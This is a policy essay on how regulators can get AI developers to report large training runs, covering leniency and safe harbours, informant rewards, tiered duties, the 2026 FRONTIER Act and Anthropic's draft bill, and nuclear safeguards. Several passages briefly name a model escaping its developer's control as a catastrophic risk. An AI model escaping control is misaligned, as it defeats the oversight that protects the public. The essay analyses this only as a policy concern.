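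In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had disclosed violations, and that those companies improved their compliance. This suggests that disclosure can be a useful sign that a company polices itself. But their *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that companies with poor records were less likely to keep commitments to police themselves, and that companies kept them more often under heavy surveillance. A compute regulator therefore shouldn't stop inspecting a developer just because the developer once disclosed a violation.

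Companies may also disclose only small violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations companies disclosed to the EPA with those its inspectors found. The typical disclosed violation was fairly minor, such as a failure to file a report. A compute regulator could likewise receive many corrections from developers that miscounted by 5% and none from a developer that hid an entire run.

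The IRS brought in more serious offenders. From 2009 it ran programmes that let Americans with secret foreign accounts avoid prosecution if they paid the tax, interest and a penalty based on the size of the account. Shortly before the programmes closed in 2018, more than 56,000 people had used them and paid $11.1 billion, according to the IRS, or about $200,000 each.

The first programme opened just after the Swiss bank UBS had admitted helping Americans evade tax. In August 2009, UBS and the Swiss government agreed to a process for handing over the details of about 4,450 accounts. The US and Swiss governments didn't publish the criteria for choosing those accounts until after the October disclosure deadline, so any American with a UBS account had reason to fear that it was among them. About 15,000 people came forward, more than three times the number of accounts in the agreement.

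Many others started declaring their accounts without admitting that they had hidden them. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020), Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues used tax records to estimate that the American crackdown led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion, most of them outside the leniency programmes. The threat of discovery seems to have mattered more than the reduced penalties. A developer that fears discovery might similarly start reporting its compute with its next model and hope that nobody asks about the previous one.

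Cartels, in which rival companies secretly agree to fix prices, provide the best evidence that leniency can also deter violations. The US Justice Department's 1978 leniency policy left the decision to prosecutors and drew about one application a year. In August 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel that the department wasn't yet investigating, and applications rose to about one a month.

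*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), by Nathan Miller, examines two decades of cartel cases. Miller reasoned that if leniency exposes more cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the change in leniency policy. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, he expected discoveries to later fall below their old level because fewer cartels would be left to find. The cases followed this pattern. Using a model, Miller estimated that the change raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59%. These figures depend on the model because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, and other changes in enforcement could explain part of the pattern.

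Leniency worked in these programmes when people expected to be found out. Polluters had seen an inspector, account holders had read about UBS, and each member of a cartel knew that another might confess first. Cartel leniency creates some of this fear itself, because only the first company to report is sure of immunity. A developer that trained a model alone has no accomplice that might confess first, but its employees know about the training run and could report it.

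### Informants as the source of that fear

An informant caused much of the fear among UBS customers. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, began telling American authorities about the bank's practices in 2007. He went to prison for his part in the scheme, and in 2012 the IRS paid him a $104 million reward.

The case of Extreme Networks, an American networking company, shows how the threat of exposure can affect when a company discloses misconduct. Employees of its Russian subsidiary had sold equipment to a weapons manufacturer and hidden the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), an internal whistleblower raised the matter in April 2022, and the company investigated, then reopened its inquiry after receiving further allegations. An investigative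 journalist contacted the company in October, and it told the Justice Department only days before the article appeared.

Under a policy the department adopted in March 2026, prosecutors generally drop the case if a company discloses in time, cooperates and corrects the problem. Extreme Networks had waited too long to qualify. It instead received an agreement not to prosecute and paid about $976,000, plus $1.5 million to the Treasury. The total was more than five times its revenue from the sales. Neither this agreement nor the one with Bosch protects individuals from prosecution, which may discourage disclosure when the managers who must approve it were involved in the violation.

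In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what leads people to speak up, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, most often harassment or unfair dismissal, and about half suffered damage to their careers.

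The sample included only people who had reported successfully, most of whom had become well known, so it can't show how many others stayed silent. Only 13% had sought anonymity, which probably understates how many want it. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems. The finding about moral motives looks more reliable because a separate study of whistleblowers in the drug industry found the same, even though those whistleblowers could claim large rewards.

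The cases also suggest that a tip about a training run could arrive late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and half went first to someone inside their organisation. A 116-day run could be over by the time officials hear of it. They could still fine the developer and restrict the model's release, but it would be too late to stop the training.

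Beri and Baker recommend paying informants a share of the resulting fine. They suggest starting from the 10% to 30% that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays, and offering more for AI because informants may give up very well-paid careers. Money was a motive in just 27% of their cases, but only four of the 30 people had used an official process that could have paid them. The experiments they cite generally find that rewards lead more people to report, though the evidence is mixed on whether money displaces moral motives.

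When an informant's reward is a percentage of the fine, a small fine means a small reward. If California paid 30% of the $1 million maximum under SB 53, an informant would receive $300,000, which may not make up for losing a job at a leading AI company. With a $100 million fine, a reward of 10% to 30% would be $10 million to $30 million. A percentage reward pays nothing if a tip leads to a restriction but no fine, so a compute law should also offer a fixed reward for revealing an unreported run.

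Rewards can also conflict with leniency. If a company hears that an employee is about to report it, it can report first and pay $30 million instead of $100 million. A 30% reward would then fall from $30 million to $9 million. Basing the reward on the full fine would protect the employee, but a 30% reward would then equal the company's entire reduced fine. Beri and Baker warn that if the reward exceeded the fine, the company and the employee could break the law together and split the profit. A reward of 10% to 20% of the full fine would be safer because it would stay further below the reduced fine.

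The law should also avoid punishing employees who raise a problem internally first. If an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the agency treats his report as if he had made it on the earlier date. A compute law could copy this rule, which would give the company a limited time to come forward.

A reward program also needs staff to review tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker cite one account that 30 to 50 employees review them, or about 500 or more tips each. A compute office should get far fewer because there are so few frontier developers, but checking even one tip may require an engineer who can read training logs.

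### Protection for informants in current law

Congress is considering rewards for people who report chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a programme at BIS that offers them financial awards, confidentiality and protection from retaliation (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026. A committee had approved the House version in April, according to congressdocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The last action that wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists for the Senate bill is "Held at the desk" in the House. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends.

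The bill would help officials find diverted chips, which matters for any register of chip holdings. But it covers only violations of export control law, so an engineer who knew that an American developer had hidden a domestic training run could not claim a reward under it.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report problems but doesn't offer them a financial reward. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

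The Act defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster may know how much compute a model used and still fall outside that definition. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general employment law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, but many employees might not know this, and an outside contractor might not qualify.

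The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees but doesn't offer rewards.

### Do amnesties teach people to wait?

An amnesty can also encourage the behaviour it forgives. If developers expect another one in two years, they can hide a run now and report it then with little penalty, and those that filed on time will regret having done so.

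Tax research partly supports this worry. In a laboratory game described in *Amazing Grace* (1990), by James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck, people declared income and faced audits. Compliance fell after an amnesty, but rose when tougher enforcement accompanied it. *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties* (2007), by Hari Luitel and Russell Sobel, found that when American states repeated amnesties, the later ones raised less money at first and cost more revenue in the long run. Dominika Langenmayr's *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (2017) concluded that the first IRS offshore programme had increased evasion, although her model shows that such a programme can still raise revenue overall.

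The IRS reduced the incentive to wait by making each offer worse than the last. The standard penalty rose from 20% of the highest account balance in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012. From 2014, people whose bank was publicly known to be under investigation had to pay 50%. Disclosures fell from about 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017, perhaps because most people willing to come forward already had.

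The same reasoning applies to the $100 million fine. Suppose a developer can pay $30 million to come forward now, or wait a year and take a 15% chance of being caught and fined in the meantime. If coming forward will still cost $30 million next year, waiting costs $40.5 million in expectation, so the developer comes forward now. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a free amnesty next year, waiting costs only $27.8 million, so it waits. If next year's ordinary price rises to $45 million and the chance of an amnesty stays the same, waiting costs about $34 million, so the developer again comes forward now.

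A permanent safe harbour whose terms get worse the longer a company waits is therefore better than occasional amnesties, except when a new law starts. A single penalty-free period makes sense then, because many companies will have chips and models that predate the law. Legislators should announce tougher inspections at the same time, as the laboratory results suggest, and avoid extending the deadline.

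### A safe harbour for compute

Such a rule would have to treat an honest miscount differently from a hidden run. SB 53 already makes a similar distinction for statements about catastrophic risk, since it excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The draft below assumes a maximum fine of $100 million.

| Situation | Deadline | What the developer must do | Fine | Effect on restriction |
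|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest estimate was wrong | 30 days after finding the error | Correct the figure and supply the logs | None | Officials decide on the corrected figure |
| The developer discovers late that a run crossed the line | 30 days after discovery, and before officials inquire | File; give a full account within 180 days; check all runs of the past five years | None | Same tests as for a filing made on time |
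| The developer misses that deadline but comes forward before officials inquire | One year after discovery | The same | $30 million, then $45 million for up to another year | Same tests as for a filing made on time |
| The developer acquired chips before the rule | 180 days after the rule starts | Declare their number, type, location and owner | None | No restriction on keeping the chips; officials can still restrict what they are used for |

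The European guidelines' 30% margin is a reasonable limit for an honest estimate, provided the developer chose its method before knowing the result. A developer whose errors always keep it below the threshold should have to explain why.

A developer that puts the chance of discovery at only 10% won't pay $30 million to come forward, so officials will have to find such developers through inspections and tips.

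Owners of older chips have broken no rule, so waiving a fine gives them no reason to report. They fear that officials will use the register to decide whose chips to restrict, so a promise of leniency has to protect them from that restriction. It should guarantee only that they can keep the chips, because a promise that covered every later use would exempt the largest existing clusters from the law. It should also exclude smuggled chips, since otherwise a buyer could make an illegal purchase lawful by declaring it.

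The safe harbour would also exclude developers that lied to officials or had used it in the previous five years, and models that had already caused serious harm. A developer excluded on any of these grounds would still have to file, and a court could treat its cooperation as a reason for a smaller fine.

The date of discovery is the easiest part of this scheme to abuse, because a developer that has known about a run for a year can claim to have noticed it last week. The law could start the 30 days when the compute total became available to the staff responsible for it, whether or not anyone looked. Chip logs usually record when that was. A senior manager should have to certify the date, and an employee who can prove the certificate is false should qualify for a reward.

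## Raising obligations in steps

Leniency helps after a developer has missed a deadline. Legislators can also make missed deadlines less likely by asking little of developers at first and adding heavier duties only for larger or more dangerous models. Four kinds of duty can form such a scale.

| Duty | What the developer does | What officials can do | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives its name, owners and contacts | Count developers and ask questions | New York's disclosure statement |
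| Notice | Tells officials about a particular run or model | Look more closely at that model | The EU notification |
| Evaluation | Lets outside experts test the model and its safeguards | Require corrections | Illinois's independent audits |
| Permission | Waits for approval | Refuse | Export licences |

Legislators often bundle these duties. In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP takes on notification, evaluation, incident reporting and security duties all at once.

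### Four small steps instead of one large one

In the first numerical example, a developer that reported its run faced an expected loss of $80 million from restriction. If crossing a single threshold triggered that whole loss, a developer just above it would give up any gain smaller than $80 million to get below it. Suppose legislators instead divide the same cost into four steps of $20 million, with thresholds at one, two, four and eight times the original. Getting just below any one threshold would then save only $20 million.

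Suppose also that a run at the original threshold costs $100 million in computing, and that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's earnings, as in the earlier algebra. With one threshold, every developer whose preferred run is up to about 2.5 times the threshold does better by cutting back to it, and the largest cut removes 60% of the run. With four thresholds, the largest cut is 41%. Developers cut back from as far as 1.7 times the lowest threshold but only 1.2 times the highest, because $20 million matters less to a company with an $800 million computing bill.

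But each extra line gives some developers a new reason to shrink their runs to stay below it. If preferred runs are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from the lowest line to 16 times that size, about a third of developers have reason to cut back under a single line and about half under four lines. With four lines, those who cut back remove 17% of the run on average, compared with 35% under a single line. About six in ten of them also stay above some lower line, so officials still know they exist.

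Raising obligations in steps also reduces the fine needed to discourage hiding runs, though not for everyone. The table uses the same figures as before: filing costs $1 million, concealment costs $10 million, and officials find three in ten hidden runs.

| Lines the run has crossed | Expected cost once officials know | Smallest sufficient fine |
|---|---|---|
| One | $20 million | $17 million |
| Two | $40 million | $63 million |
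| Three | $60 million | $110 million |
| Four | $80 million | $157 million |

If there were only one line, every developer above it would be in the position shown in the bottom row. Steps therefore help a great deal with medium-sized runs but not with the largest, which officials most want to know about. They also make small lies less attractive. A developer above all four lines that files but understates its total by one step saves only $20 million if nobody notices, and a fine of about $13 million is enough to deter it.

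More lines also mean more disputes about how to count compute. If the true total can be up to 30% higher than an honest estimate, and the lines are a factor of two apart, about 38% of the totals reported between two lines could belong above the upper one. Spacing the lines a factor of ten apart reduces that share to about 11%, but makes each increase in obligations larger if the total burden stays the same.

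The permission step doesn't need a compute threshold. If officials require permission only for models that do badly on a safety test, a developer can't avoid the requirement by using slightly less compute. It might look for easier tests instead, so officials or an independent evaluator would have to choose the tests.

### Escalating from persuasion to sanction

Regulators can also increase pressure depending on how a company behaves. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if the company doesn't cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, where most cases should end, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. When the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

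They treat regulation as a repeated game. A company that expects leniency if it cooperates and a penalty if it defies the regulator usually does better by cooperating. Persuasion works partly because the company knows what the regulator could do next. A regulator that punished every lapse severely would teach even willing companies to hide their mistakes.

Some of the best evidence for escalation comes from air pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat violators of the Clean Air Act more harshly than first offenders. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer fitted a model to industrial plants' records and estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency fined all violators alike. Trust also seems to help. In the 1990s, Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that Australian nursing homes complied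 better after inspectors treated their managers as trustworthy.

Other studies are less favourable, especially to the lower levels of the pyramid. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that a fine on one mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, while sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) tested the theory on Australian businesses that had dealt with the competition regulator and found only partial support. Companies can also misread a regulator's intentions. Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk (2009) reported that businesses saw Dutch food safety inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be.

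Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid when a risk is potentially catastrophic. This is a more serious difficulty for AI, because a regulator can't send a warning letter about a model that might escape its developer's control and then wait to see whether the letter works.

An AI regulator should therefore escalate slowly when filings are late or careless and quickly when there is danger. The European Commission's preference for technical dialogue before fines fits the slower approach. California and New York have mild measures but few severe ones, because their AI laws cap fines at a few million dollars and give their offices no power to halt a model. The mill study suggests that warnings from such offices would achieve little.

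### Making a report worth filing

A developer is more likely to file a report if it gets something in return, such as a deadline after which it may proceed if regulators have not responded. American merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

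A deadline for officials to object is worth a lot to a developer with expensive chips. An idle cluster of 25,000 chips costs $1.2 million a day at the earlier rental price, so a 20% chance of a 90-day review has an expected cost of $21.6 million. If the developer files when training starts and officials have 30 days to object, the deadline passes during a 116-day run and the developer loses no time. Officials would need another short period to examine the finished model.

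An office with too few engineers could let a model through because it ran out of time to review it. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before the US regulator's deadlines had more safety problems later, although the regulator disputed their analysis. A compute law could pause the deadline while a developer leaves questions unanswered. It should also let officials act on new evidence after the deadline, or a developer could hold back bad news until the deadline has passed.

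The EU instead lets a provider argue, under Article 52 of the AI Act, that its model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. The article sets no deadline for the Commission to answer such an argument, so a provider can't count on relief before it releases the model.

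A rebuttal right mainly encourages developers with good evidence to file, because a developer with worrying test results gains nothing from it. If good evidence lowers a developer's chance of restriction from 20% to 2%, the fine needed to make that developer file falls from $157 million to zero.

A regulator can reward a record of accurate reporting with faster licences. Under the Validated End-User scheme, which BIS has run since 2007, approved foreign companies can receive certain goods subject to American export controls without a licence for each shipment. In return, they disclose details of their business, keep records and accept visits from American officials. BIS created a version for data centres in 2024. A compute regulator could similarly give quicker decisions to a developer whose past reports matched its cloud bills.

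Losing trusted status also works as a penalty for a developer caught lying. If the status saves 30 days of delay on one model, it is worth $36 million, many times the maximum fine in California. But the penalty works only if the developer expects the status to last. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China. It described the arrangement as a loophole and didn't accuse either company of breaking the terms. A developer that sees a trusted company lose its status for policy reasons will value trusted status less.

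### Two federal texts from 2026

Two texts that reached Congress in 2026 combine these duties differently. The FRONTIER Act came out of months of negotiations in which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, tried to get a Democrat to sign on to a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI. Representative Lori Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

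Under the FRONTIER Act, coverage depends on how much compute a developer uses, and a covered developer's obligations depend on its spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. "Large" and "very large" frontier developers form two higher tiers, based on how much a company and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. Rep. Scott Franklin, another sponsor, told Ripon Advance that tying coverage to large research investments would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

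In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a policy framework covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company then turned it into a draft bill and circulated the draft to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce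 Department. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The two texts use almost the same measure of harm. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The texts differ more in who can stop a model and how.

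| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Size of developer | Two higher tiers, based on AI spending | Large developers only |
| Evaluators | Need a licence | Register, and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A federal judge, if Commerce proves its case |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them | Overrides them, and stops states from suspending models |

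Anthropic's draft would also cover large developers' models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. But the FRONTIER Act would give the government much more power over the models it covers than Anthropic's draft would.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates objected mostly to the court procedure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. The draft would also stop states from suspending models, so he concluded that it probably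 makes a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.

Critics also doubted the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, and the draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. Hashim, however, found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

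Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He compared its court procedure with those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government never uses it. He said the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it.

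Mowshowitz replied that those hazards are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue afterwards, with a right to challenge the decision quickly in court. He acknowledges that officials could abuse this power, especially by threatening to use it, but points out that the government already acted this way against Anthropic's Fable model, without any formal procedure.

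Both sides have a point about abuse and delay, and an emergency order that expires unless a court confirms it within days would address much of each. Anthropic's own framework included a similar option. The draft's ban on other agencies suspending a model is harder to defend. According to TechSpot, it would cover any other department, agency or office and apply to a model's development, deployment or internal use. Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls, but developers and officials would probably have to go to court to learn whether the ban or those powers prevail.

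David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft from the opposite direction. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and argued that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If compute were the only test, he would be right. At $2 an hour per chip and the usual assumptions about chip speed, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many startups can afford. But few startups earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on research, so the framework's size test would exempt nearly all of them for now. His word "eventually" matters, because a successful startup could pass $500 million within a few years, though it would hardly be small by then.

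Anthropic began to retreat on state laws within days of the leak, when Cimino promised to rewrite that part of the draft. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

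A week later Amodei conceded that the draft should not have looked like a complete bill and that its override of state law was too broad, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He also said regulation should be able to delay or prevent the release of a model that poses a major safety risk. Anthropic would support state and federal bills that fit these principles, or seek changes to existing ones. This is a clear change of position on state law, but it leaves open how much the government would have to prove before stopping a model.

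### What a high bar does to honesty

A narrow power to restrict models makes most developers more willing to report. Under the reporting inequality given earlier, a developer that expects a 2% chance of restriction will file without the threat of a fine, while one that expects a 20% chance will file only if the fine is very large. The drawback is that officials will learn about some dangerous models they can't stop.

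Suppose that developers carry out 100 large runs and that officials with a broad power would restrict 20 of the resulting models. If unrestricted, two of the 20 would each cause 10 units of harm and the other 18 would each cause one, for a total of 38. If the developers of all 20 hide their runs to avoid the broad power, and inspectors find three in ten, officials prevent about 11 units. A narrow power that covers only the two worst models prevents more harm, 20 units, if every developer reports.

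This result depends on a few models being far more dangerous than the rest. If each of the other 18 would cause three units of harm instead of one, the broad power would prevent about 22 units even with all 20 developers hiding.

It also depends on the developers of the two worst models reporting them, which is doubtful. A developer that has seen alarming test results knows that even a narrow power will probably apply to its model. If those two developers hide their models, the narrow power prevents only about six units, even with honest filings from the other 98.

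Requiring developers to register before training starts would help with this. Nobody has test results at that point, so most developers expect roughly the same small chance of restriction and have little to fear from filing. They could later try to play down what the tests find, but officials would know that the model exists and could send an evaluator. The evaluator must then be independent, which is the part of Anthropic's draft that its critics trust least.

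Requiring that a risk be imminent can also make officials act too late. A developer may know months before release that its safeguards are too weak. If officials have to wait until the danger is close, they miss the period when the developer could fix the problem most easily.

Officials can also restrict developers for failing to report. One option in Anthropic's June framework would let an agency seek a ban on releasing further models until a developer had completed its missing risk reports and evaluations. A developer that fears being unable to release its next model would then have a reason to file. This works only when officials know that a report is missing, so it suits developers already on the register better than those that have never been on it.

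### How steps fail

A reporting threshold can effectively fall without anyone changing it. The $10,000 threshold for American cash reports dates from the early 1970s, when that sum bought about as much as $80,000 does now, so banks report many payments that would have fallen below the threshold then. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold gradually applies to smaller companies.

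Legislators may also lower a threshold on purpose. That can be sensible when developers learn to do more with less compute, but the prospect makes developers more worried about registering. Suppose a developer on the lowest step, with an expected cost of $20 million, thinks there is a 50% chance that the next two steps will move down to its size. Registering now carries another $20 million in expected future costs, and the fine needed to make the developer file rises from $17 million to $63 million. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, which would keep them current but renew the worry each time. The agency could reduce that worry by announcing changes well ahead and applying them only to runs that start afterwards.

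Duties can also accumulate at one step, because legislators tend to attach new requirements to existing thresholds. In French labour law, they accumulated at 50 employees, when a firm had to set up a works council and take on many other duties. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many French firms stayed just below that size. If a legislature added $10 million a year in expected costs to a $20 million compute step, the step would reach $80 million in six years and the original problem would return.

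Since 2020, France has applied the duties at many of these thresholds only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. That is far too long for AI, because a developer would have replaced its model several times by then. A delay of a few months between registration and the heavier duties could still spread the cost, as long as officials could act immediately on an imminent danger.

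Companies can also change some of the features that define their tier, for example by dividing the business between several legal entities or deciding which products count as AI. The FRONTIER Act limits this by including affiliates and adding up three years of spending, so a company can't leave the top tier by postponing one project. A revenue test is easier to avoid and misses a developer that keeps its best models for its own use. Research spending is harder to understate because companies claim tax relief on it and so have a reason to report a high figure to the tax office. A regulator can compare that figure with the one it was given and ask about any difference.

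## Checking that reports are complete: the experience of nuclear safeguards

Officials can make that comparison only for companies they already know about. If a developer has never filed a report, or a data centre is not on any register, officials have no figure to check. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades, and in 1991 they learned how badly a system can fail when it checks only what people choose to declare.

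Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. These checks are called *safeguards*.

Inspectors distinguish between *correctness*, meaning that what a country declared is true, and *completeness*, meaning that it declared everything it should have. IAEA training slides link correctness to assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, and completeness to assurance that the country has no undeclared material. A compute report can fail in either way. A developer might understate one model's total, or report that total accurately but omit another model.

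### How inspectors balance the books

Inspectors treat a nuclear site much as an auditor treats a bank account, as Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues explain in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (2019). They start with the stock at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there now:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

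Suppose a plant starts the year with 80 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg. According to its records, 70 kg should remain. If inspectors measure 69.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for.

The result is almost never zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors need to know how large a gap matters. They use the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Half a kilogram of missing plutonium is well below that, but the same loss every year for 16 years would add up to a significant quantity.

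At a large plant, measurement error alone can exceed the significant quantity. A 1% error on five tonnes of plutonium is 50 kg, enough for six bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has touched the material since the last count.

The IAEA also estimates how quickly a country could turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days and spent reactor fuel one to three months. Inspectors have to check more often when the time is shorter.

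Inspectors don't have to measure everything. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a store of 40 cans, each holding about 2 kg of plutonium, from which somebody has emptied four. The missing 8 kg is one significant quantity. If inspectors pick 18 cans at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. They can tell that a can is empty by lifting it, but they need precise instruments to notice a small amount missing from each of many cans.

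### What the balance missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Part of the work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, next to buildings that inspectors had visited routinely. They had access only to the site's declared locations. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told a US Senate committee that the secret enrichment programmes were "in the billion-dollar range".

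Even perfect accounting for Iraq's declared material would not have exposed material Iraq had never declared. After the war, the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq at any time. They still couldn't search the whole country, so they relied on other governments to tell them where to look.

Inspectors did better in the next test, when they used evidence that North Korea didn't control to show that its declaration was incomplete. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium from a limited number of fuel rods. Inspectors analysed the plutonium and samples from the surroundings, and found signs of more extensive work. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993.

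The IAEA changed its rules in response to these cases. Countries had been describing new facilities only 60 to 90 days before nuclear material arrived, when the building might already be finished. From 1992 its board expected them to report as soon as they decided to build. A compute law could similarly require notice of a large data centre at the planning stage, when officials still have time to decide how to inspect it.

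A larger change was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board adopted in 1997. Countries that accept it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and fuel research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors get access to more places, including undeclared ones, and can take environmental samples there. The protocol is voluntary, so a country that is hiding nuclear activities can decline it.

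A country that accepts the protocol can earn less intensive inspections at some of its facilities. The IAEA can reduce them if it finds no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country and concludes that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use.

### Was candour rewarded?

The treatment of countries that disclosed hidden work, or whose work others exposed, has varied widely.

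| Country | What it had hidden | How the world learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Nuclear weapons, which it had already dismantled | It opened its sites from 1991 and announced the weapons in 1993 | The IAEA verified the dismantling, and no penalty followed |
| Libya | Equipment and designs bought for a weapons programme | It renounced the programme in December 2003, after secret talks and the seizure of a shipment | The United States lifted most sanctions and restored relations; rebels with NATO air support overthrew the government in 2011 |
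| South Korea | Small experiments with enriched uranium and plutonium | It told the IAEA in 2004 | The board expressed serious concern but did not report it to the Security Council |
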